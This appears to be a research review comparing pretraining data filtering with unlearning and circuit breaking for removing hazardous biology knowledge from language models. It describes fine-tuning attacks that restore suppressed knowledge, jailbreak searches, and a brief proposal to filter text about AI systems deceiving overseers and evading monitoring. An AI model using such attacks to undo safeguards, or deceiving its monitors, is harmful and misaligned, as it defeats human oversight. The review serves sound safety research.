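The team scored the models on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. The robust multiple-choice test has the 868 questions left after the team discarded 405 that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. In the cloze test, which has 1,076 questions and shows the model no choices, the researcher calculates

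score = (1/n) Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far)

for each of the four possible answers, where n is the length of the answer, and counts the highest-scoring one as the model's choice. Dividing by n prevents short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
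| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% | 42.73% |

On the cloze test, the strong filter reduced the model to guessing. The multiple-choice result is weaker, since both filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points, so the difference between the two filters could easily be luck. Elsewhere in the paper, the same three models score 43.2%, 34.7% and 33.9% on the multiple-choice test, which is another reason not to read much into small differences.

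The filtered models may have done better on multiple choice because they could rule out some answers with ordinary biology or because they were good at the format. The format seems to matter, since annealing, which included many question-and-answer exercises, raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score by 4.7 points but its cloze score by only 0.3.

If the filter had removed many of those exercises, the filtered models might have scored lower from lack of practice. The team checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust test, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points. Lack of practice is therefore a poor explanation for the filtered model's lower score.

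Filtering did little damage to general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by 1.71 points with the strong filter and by 0.10 with the weak one, and some of the loss may come from MMLU's questions on biology and virology. The weak-filter model averaged 57.88% across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension, compared with 56.05% for the unfiltered model. Almost all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which scores varied widely between models. The other three scores barely changed, so the safer conclusion is that filtering did no measurable harm to the abilities these benchmarks cover.

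At this point, circuit breaking looked at least as good as filtering. The team tried it alone and with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to suppress unwanted knowledge even when its activations are altered to bring that knowledge out. The combination beat both filters on multiple choice and tied with the strong filter on the cloze test. It also needed no new pretraining run. A researcher looking only at the usual benchmark scores would have had good reason to choose circuit breaking.

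The results were also mixed when the team attacked the models through their prompts. Circuit breaking did better when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with their answers. Filtering did better on average when a program searched for a string of characters that, placed before a question, made the model more likely to answer correctly. When the team altered the models' activations directly, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better on multiple choice, and filtering held up better on the cloze test.

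### Fine-tuning the knowledge in

The methods differed much more when the team changed the weights. It fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 papers of the WMDP forget set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. It ran this attack four times per model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training only small added matrices. The scores of models trained with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models' scores also rose, but they were still clearly below the unfiltered model's when the attack ended.

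Circuit breaking also failed when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. Fine-tuning on the same articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is the best evidence in the study that filtering prevents a model from learning something, while circuit breaking only makes the knowledge hard to reach. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its own harmless documents might therefore accidentally remove the safeguard.

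O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the post-training methods. They also fine-tuned for longer than any earlier study they found. Among ten earlier studies of attacks on models with at least a billion weights, the longest attack ran for 3,000 steps. However, that attack used one example per step, and some studies with fewer steps used much bigger batches. The *Deep Ignorance* attack processed 160,000 examples in total, while none of the others processed more than 64,000. By that measure, it was about two and a half times as large as the biggest earlier attack, which is a smaller increase than in the number of steps.

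To check whether the papers were a poor choice of training text for the attack, the team fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on 80,000 of the documents in the annealing text that the classifier had rated most suspicious. Over the same number of tokens, these documents raised the scores less than the WMDP papers did, so the papers were the stronger attack. The team adds that an attacker who had everything the filter removed might do better.

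In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute says that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, since the filtered models did learn from the attack. The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

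The team hopes that attackers will struggle to find enough good data. The WMDP papers and questions were already expensive to put together, and collecting truly hazardous material could require scarcer expertise. The attackers in the experiment didn't have this problem because they already had the WMDP papers. The team leaves open the question of how much effort a real attacker would need to put into collecting data for fine-tuning to work.

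In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise some doubt about what these attacks measure. They retested the released strong-filter and unfiltered models after changing the weights in a way that left a model's answers the same but altered how quickly it learned from fine-tuning. Depending on which model they changed, the gap between the two could almost disappear or reverse. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own.

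That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The retest used three runs of fewer than 300 steps with a simple training method, while the original attack was more than 30 times as long. On questions kept out of the fine-tuning data, the altered filtered model still scored somewhat below the unaltered unfiltered one, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But Rosati and colleagues show that the speed of relearning depends on more than the knowledge a model contains, so slow recovery under one kind of attack doesn't guarantee slow recovery under others.

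### Answers in the prompt

Filtering keeps information out of the weights, but a user can put the same information in the prompt. To test whether filtered models could use it there, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers. The filtered models scored close to chance when given only the question (the closed-book version), but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when also given the abstract (the open-book version).

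This is a serious limitation now that many models can search the web and read what they find. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the dangerous information doesn't need the model to repeat it. That is a fair point about facts, but less convincing if the person needs the model to explain a difficult paper or combine findings from several. The open-book questions only tested whether a model could find an answer in one abstract.

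Circuit breaking did much better than filtering when the abstract was in the prompt, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract. The two methods therefore work well together, and the team recommends using both. However, none of the models withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned them and then supplied the abstract.

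The team also tried adding false information to the filtered data. Claude rewrote the WMDP papers with incorrect biology, and the team mixed the results into the annealing text. This made the models slightly slower to learn during some attacks, but it often raised their scores on dangerous biology, which false papers should have lowered. The team suspects that the models got better at guessing because they became more familiar with biology vocabulary. If so, WMDP-Bio scores can overstate how much a model knows, even on the stricter versions.

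### How far the result extends to unlearning

The experiment compared filtering with only one family of post-training methods, circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues chose it because it had been the most resistant to tampering in an earlier comparison, and latent adversarial training had improved it a little in another study. They did not test gradient ascent or RMU, the usual method for WMDP. In their blog post, they say the work did not focus on unlearning and suggest a comparison with unlearning algorithms as a next step.

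Many unlearning methods would probably still give similar results. Circuit breaking and RMU both scramble a model's activations for unwanted material, and other researchers had repeatedly restored knowledge after RMU with much shorter attacks. More recently, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a range of well-known unlearning methods and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. This supports the case against unlearning, but it also suggests caution about filtering, because the main attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used a single learning rate. The filtered models might have learned the unwanted material sooner at a different rate.

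This experiment can't rule out that a future method could do better than circuit breaking. It also didn't compare the filtered models with RMU under exactly the same attack. Rathi and Radford later ran that comparison on smaller models.

Another reason for caution is that the filter may have done better on WMDP-Bio than it would on a different test of dangerous biology. The team used the WMDP papers both to build the blocklist and to attack the models, then tested the models on questions that experts had written partly from those papers. A developer would not normally know which questions an attacker cared about, and might build a filter that missed some of them. This overlap doesn't make the comparison unfair to circuit breaking, since unlearning methods also start from a forget set like this one.

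### One size of model and one subject

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They were small for 2025 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. They only handle text and were not trained to follow instructions, so they can't act as assistants. A more capable model might work out missing facts from the remaining training data, and the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues list this among the questions for later work.

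The study also covers only biology, which it tests almost entirely with multiple-choice questions or variants of them. The researchers did not ask the models to plan an experiment or help a novice through one. The team doubts that the result extends to toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, since a model can show these without specialised knowledge.

Filtering may be less durable in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The *Deep Ignorance* results therefore don't establish a general rule about removing biological data from AI systems.

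### Who made the experiment possible

Three of the paper's ten authors are from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and seven are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two of the seven also worked at the University of Oxford. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea, Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining, and Casper led the attacks and the work on circuit breaking.

CoreWeave, a company that rents out processors, donated the GPUs that the team used to develop the filters. The team also had a $476,000 pretraining contract and time on Isambard, but still stopped training the models early, partly for financial reasons.

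One of the ten, Tomek Korbak, had studied filtering in 2023 in models with 124 million weights. He worked on a model about 55 times as large only after joining the institute. One person's career is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that researchers outside companies could study filtering in small models and needed institutional support to study it in larger ones.

Besides hardware, the experiment depended on the WMDP papers and questions. EleutherAI had already trained a Pythia model of the same size in 2023, but the WMDP material did not appear until March 2024.

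O'Brien and colleagues suggested that safeguards stayed weak partly because of a past focus on post-training methods. The ICLR version omits this suggestion, but the results give it some support. The strong-filter model did no better than chance on the cloze test and kept almost all of its general knowledge. Delaney and colleagues had worried that a filtered model would infer the missing facts or lose too much general ability. It took a pretraining experiment to show that both worries were largely mistaken for a model of this size.

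## Filtering experiments at Anthropic and on small models

*Deep Ignorance* tested one subject, one model size and one family of alternative methods. In 2025 and 2026, other groups varied all three, mostly with models small enough to train on a single server. Their experiments include the comparison with RMU that O'Brien and colleagues left for future work, and some suggest that filtering can backfire.

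### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. They trained the models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew on a larger pool of documents so that both had the same number of examples.

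On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, which looks odd for a drop of 2.9 points, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing. The share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing that survived filtering is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

so the filter removed about a third of it. The team gives an error of ±0.4 points for each score, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. By the same measure, the two main filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 50% of the lead on the robust multiple-choice test, though the questions were not the same.

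The filter drops every document that a classifier scores above a threshold. The team tried several thresholds and highlighted one at which the model lost no significant ability in science, mathematics, code or prose. Picking the threshold after seeing the results probably makes the filter look a little better than it would on new questions.

Choosing a classifier without pretraining turned out to be hard. The team had no labelled documents to test its classifiers on, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary science questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of Claude that does not refuse. Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best at telling them apart. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged,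 was 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

Models trained on data filtered by the small model and then by Sonnet did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though adding Sonnet should have improved the filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote. A group with enough compute to test classifiers but not to pretrain on the filtered data would have had good reason to choose the worse filter.

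Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized. The experiment supports the finding that filtering can reduce dangerous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, but it provides no evidence about tamper resistance because the team left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

### Removing words instead of documents

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford questioned whether a filter should remove whole documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French although its training documents were in English, apparently from short French phrases quoted inside them. Medical knowledge could get past a document filter in the same way. Dropping every document with any medical content would prevent this, but it would leave only about 23% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's web text, because the rest contained medical tokens.

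In token filtering, a classifier labels each token in a document as medical or not, and the model trains normally on the non-medical tokens. Loss masking, the milder version, lets the model read the medical tokens but gives it no training signal for predicting them. Removal, the stricter version, also replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model never sees it.

Training such a classifier requires labels for millions of individual tokens. Rathi and Radford got them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which match a recognisable subject. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a classifier with 224 million weights to reproduce these labels. Classifiers trained on labels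 for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well.

Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and by the autoencoder's labels about half the tokens in those documents were not medical, so token filtering discards less non-medical text. They trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds. For the same harm to medical performance, token filtering consistently harmed biology performance less.

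Rathi and Radford measure the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text, work out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and calculate

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model would need

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold and token removal one of more than 7,000-fold. Compute grows with the square of model size at the fixed ratio of tokens to weights used here, so the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million weights, so the exact figure of 7,000 depends on how the curve continues below that size. The slowdown from both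 methods grew with model size.

Loss on medical text also overstates the effect of filtering, because the filter acts on it directly. On two sets of medical exam questions, document filtering and token filtering both brought the largest model close to random guessing, so the practical difference was much smaller than the gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests. The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model gave an answer about contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as the causes.

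Filtering also had to start early. Loss masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through training than when they used it throughout. This limits what a university group can learn if it saves compute by taking someone else's partly trained checkpoint and filtering only the remaining text.

### Methods between filtering and unlearning

A filter can only remove text it detects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model on the unwanted text but tried to confine what it learned from that text to weights they could delete afterwards. They call the method selective gradient masking, and their main test was to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia.

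In each layer, the researchers reserved a small part of the network for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which relate tokens to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved weights changed. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The model trained normally on the remaining articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

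The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missed labels. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Once the reserved weights had started to specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

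Filtering also weakened the Wikipedia model's general knowledge, to the level of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was equivalent to 38% less compute. The loss on these neighbouring subjects was 7% with a filter that removed only biology articles, and 67% with one that also removed articles on the neighbouring subjects.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone to serve as the retrained reference model. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model still learned the language much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to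 copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

This is a serious problem for how researchers judge unlearning. Benchmarks such as TOFU compare an unlearned model's answers with those of a retrained reference model. The bilingual model could have matched its reference almost perfectly in such a comparison even though its Korean could still be recovered from the weights. Researchers therefore have to attack both models as well as comparing their answers.

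The same experiment suggested a remedy, which is to unlearn first and then distil the unlearned model into a fresh one. The fresh model copies what the unlearned model does and never acquires what it merely suppresses. But training a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

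α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the final model more resistant but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering's resistance while using 60% to 80% of the compute for retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

This saves many labels but only a modest amount of compute. The researchers also tried the method on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, a released model they lacked the compute to treat as thoroughly. They used a low α of 0.25 and a repair run on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used for pretraining. The model became more resistant, but its MMLU score fell by nearly five points, a trade-off similar to that of existing methods. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair run and expect developers with more compute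 to do better. A university group that chose this method because it lacked the compute for pretraining would still need much of that compute for the repair.

DETER, the EPFL method that mixes steps of gradient ascent into filtered pretraining, adds only about 2% to the compute. To test whether timing matters, Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining. In their model with 521 million weights, an attacker needed 13.5 times as much medical text as with filtering alone if gradient ascent took place during pretraining, but only 6% more if it took place afterwards. This old unlearning method may therefore have been weak less because of its objective than because of when researchers applied it, and they could apply it earlier only if they were pretraining a model themselves.

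### How much longer filtered models resist

Three of these studies measured how much fine-tuning text an attacker needs before a model predicts text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Study and model size | Method | Text needed to catch up |
|---|---|---:|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million tokens |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
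| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| | Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion weights | Document filtering | 1.5 times as much as RMU |
| | Loss masking | 3 times as much as RMU |
| | Token removal | 13 times as much as RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion weights | Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
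| | Token removal | 0.23 million tokens |
| | DETER | 2.09 million tokens |

Rathi and Radford summarise their result as a tenfold advantage for filtering over unlearning, but that figure applies only to token removal. Document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, did only 1.5 times as well as the unlearning method RMU. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, filtering out whole articles did six or seven times as well as RMU.

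One likely reason for the difference is how much unwanted text each filter let through. Rathi and Radford set their classifiers to balance missed medical text against wrongly removed text. Glarou and Jaggi found that a similar setting on their own document classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the data, so they chose a stricter one that caught 99%. Rathi and Radford also used a different attack, searching for the learning rate that worked fastest against each model, which is a tougher and fairer test than using a single rate.

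In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data, and it resisted about 1.5 times as long as the model with filtering alone. This shows that RMU adds a little to filtering, but it doesn't contradict the two studies, because Glarou and Jaggi did not test RMU on an unfiltered model. Their result for token removal does qualify the tenfold advantage, which is best read as the result for one method at one model size. Token removal did only about twice as well as document filtering in their experiment, compared with nearly nine times as well in Rathi and Radford's. Their model was smaller and their document filter stricter, and either difference could account for some of the gap.

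The absolute numbers are more worrying for filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, while the *Deep Ignorance* models were still behind after 305 million tokens. The main reason for this difference is probably what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, counted a model as having caught up once it predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model can get better at that by learning how medical papers are written.

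Glarou and Jaggi's data support this explanation. Before the attack, their filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's on answers to medical questions. When it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, the difference was 1.54, so it had learned to predict the papers without getting better at the questions. The text counts are useful for comparing methods within a study, but they are a poor measure of how soon an attacker would have a model with medical knowledge.

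In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the attacker needed much more text to catch up. Biology made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the 3.7 billion tokens in their Wikipedia data, so the attacker had to supply well over half as much biology as the filter had removed. A tenth of that amount was enough to undo RMU. One would expect this if filtering had kept the knowledge out of the model and RMU had only hidden it.

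### Toxic language

Filtering has worked less well for abusive text. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without such text were worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, arguing that developers should sometimes add toxic text. At Harvard, they trained models with about 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up from 0% to 25% of the data.

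They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which finds the direction in a model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations toward the harmless side. The table gives average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
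|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO, a form of preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering exaggerates the benefit, because it damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. With weak steering, the damage was about the same for both, and the 4chan model was still less than half as toxic as the clean one. The benefit shrank when the share of 4chan posts went above 10%.

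Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more abusive text forms a clearer internal concept of abuse, which the treatment can then target more precisely. They also report that the 4chan model was harder to jailbreak under strong steering. Attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts, compared with 46% for the clean model. That difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also made use of unsafe text. They inserted a special marker at random points in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of its length, and never in safe text. The model learned to associate the marker with unsafe content, so software could later steer it away from continuations in which the marker was likely to appear. Rathi and Radford cite this work and Li and colleagues' as evidence that a model trained on less toxic text can be harder to align when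 given toxic requests.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Rathi and Radford argue that these results do not conflict with their own because toxicity and medicine are different kinds of target. Medicine is knowledge, much of it expressed in words that rarely appear elsewhere, while toxicity is a tendency to use mostly ordinary words abusively. A filtered model can therefore refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Refusing toxic requests requires distinguishing abusive from ordinary uses of familiar words, which a model can't do without examples.

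They tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones, which fits the distinction. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge can therefore make a model harder to control, at least when the filter removes whole documents. The models with filtered tokens were also worse than the unfiltered model at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model discuss one subject and refuse the other.

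The distinction is better stated in terms of whether a harmful act requires specialist knowledge. A model trained without virology may fail to refuse a request for a virus protocol, but it can offer little help. Insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues' clean model was trained on almost no toxic text and still scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity, only eight points below the model trained on 4chan. For this kind of harm, filtering removes examples that would help with later training and leaves most of the ability in place.

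Some proposed uses of filtering involve both knowledge and tendencies. Anthropic's team and Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how an AI system might deceive the people overseeing it. This could affect both a model's knowledge of how a particular monitoring system works and its inclination to evade that system. None of these experiments tested whether filtering would reduce the inclination or make it harder to train away.

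### From small models to large ones

The results of the small experiments match those of *Deep Ignorance* on the main points. Filtering did little harm to unrelated abilities in models with 113 million to 6.9 billion weights. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, general knowledge improved, because the filtered models were trained with the same compute on more text about other subjects. Most of the harm was to knowledge of subjects close to the filtered ones. In every direct comparison, filtered models also resisted fine-tuning for longer than models altered after training, by factors ranging from 1.5 to more than ten.

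The experiments on small models could not show whether filtering prevents anything dangerous. Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, write that their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Experiments on models this weak also can't show whether a more capable model would work out the missing facts from related material, or use them competently if a search engine supplied them.

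It is also uncertain whether the results will hold as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues expect it to become less effective at much larger sizes, because bigger models learn more from each example and might pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse for this reason. *Deep Ignorance* shows that filtering still works at 6.9 billion weights, but it tested only one size and a different subject, so it can't show how effectiveness changes with size. Finding out would take a series of models extending well beyond 6.9 billion weights, which again requires a large cluster.

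### What the small experiments cost

Most of the individual training runs were well within an academic lab's means. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would take about 36 minutes to pretrain on one H100, and the Wikipedia model about three hours, according to the 6PD formula and the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* runs. Small runs often use the hardware less efficiently. Li and colleagues report up to 12 hours on 16 H100s for each of their models, or 192 GPU-hours, at least twice what the formula suggests. Renting that much GPU time would still cost only about $530 at the October 2026 price.

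Rathi and Radford trained their models of up to 521 million weights on two H200s and the two larger sizes on eight. Their main comparison covers six model sizes, each trained once on unfiltered text and once with each of three kinds of filtering. By the same formula, all 24 runs would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, which is six days on eight H100s or about $3,100 in rent. Going by Khandelwal and colleagues' timings, a group with four A100s would need about a month for all six sizes, or about two days if it stopped at 521 million weights. The typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey could have managed the two-day version.

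Rathi and Radford's full study was much bigger than its main comparison, because they also retrained series of models with different thresholds, deliberately corrupted labels, weaker classifiers and later starting points. They say the project would have taken about ten times as long without a colleague's help with compute. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported Rathi and Shilov, and Lee's team worked within MATS, a research training programme. Only the Harvard and EPFL studies came from university groups working on their own.

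A university group could therefore have run a smaller version of the medical experiment before 2025, but it would have had to invent much of the method. The web text and sparse autoencoders that Rathi and Radford used both date from 2024. Rathi and Radford also complain that the available tests came mostly from unlearning research, and either required abilities that only large models have or checked whether a model had forgotten particular facts. They had to build their own test sets of medical, biological and general text for their smaller models.

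## What developers disclose about filtering and how research has responded

Companies that train the largest models are best placed to test whether filtering still works at that size. They have disclosed some information about their filters, but too little for outsiders to evaluate the filters.

### What developers write about their training data

Most information about developers' filtering comes from system cards, the reports on training and safety tests that they publish with new models. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported using classifiers to filter out several kinds of data, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added that filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context, so most of its effective safeguards came after pretraining.

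OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the weapons filters from GPT-4o to do this.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards are vaguer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions safety classifiers that reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, but its only example is sexual material, including material involving minors. The training-data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information.

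The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of what a model trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, "filtered for quality and safety". In response to the official form's question about removing illegal content, OpenAI says its measures may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. The question doesn't cover most virology papers, because they are legal, and the summary doesn't mention weapons knowledge.

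Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "deduplication and classification" among the company's filtering methods. The classifier could be used to filter out weapons text or badly written web pages. The evidence for Google and Meta is mainly second-hand. Shilov and colleagues list both among developers that have adopted filtering, citing the technical report on Google's Gemma 3 models, but do not describe what either company removed.

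In these statements, the developers don't report how much text they removed or how removing it affected the model's knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues made the same complaint about developers.

Developers' statements about filtering are decent evidence that a company has a filter and thinks it worth running, but poor evidence of how strong the filter is. "We filtered hazardous biology" would accurately describe both the weakest filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which left some of the dangerous knowledge in place, and the strongest, which removed about nine times as many pretraining documents. An outsider also can't tell whether OpenAI has stopped filtering out biology since gpt-oss or only stopped mentioning it.

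Measuring a filter's effect requires comparing the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. For a leading model, that would mean a second pretraining run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so compute limits companies as well as universities. But a company can measure the effect on a pair of smaller models and publish the result, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic. They did not say whether any commercial Claude model had been trained on data screened by that filter.

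### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

The cards are more informative about how dangerous the finished models are. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, despite whatever data the company filtered out. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, nobody can tell how much the filtering reduced this ability.

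Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the company's November models. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, but they wanted to make the public version by unlearning.

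Safeguards outside the weights are easier to correct than pretraining filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from experts, then retrained the classifier to allow more harmless questions. Fixing an overcautious pretraining filter would require further pretraining.

OpenAI also lists several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6: safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can interrupt an answer, and scans of some conversations. Neither company lists unlearning in its summary of safeguards. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes companies in general as limiting access to such knowledge through classifiers and refusal training. Despite hundreds of papers on unlearning, no developer seems to have reported using it to remove dangerous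 knowledge from a deployed model.

A shortage of compute can't explain why the largest companies publish so little about filtering. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests) in GPT-5.6. That is nearly four times what Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B. A company that can use this much compute on one kind of test has enough for an experiment like *Deep Ignorance*. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune much the same: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

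### Whether filtering can be precise enough

Anthropic looked into filtering pretraining data but decided against using it as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why on X. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed other researchers to the explanation in early 2026, and O'Brien replied.

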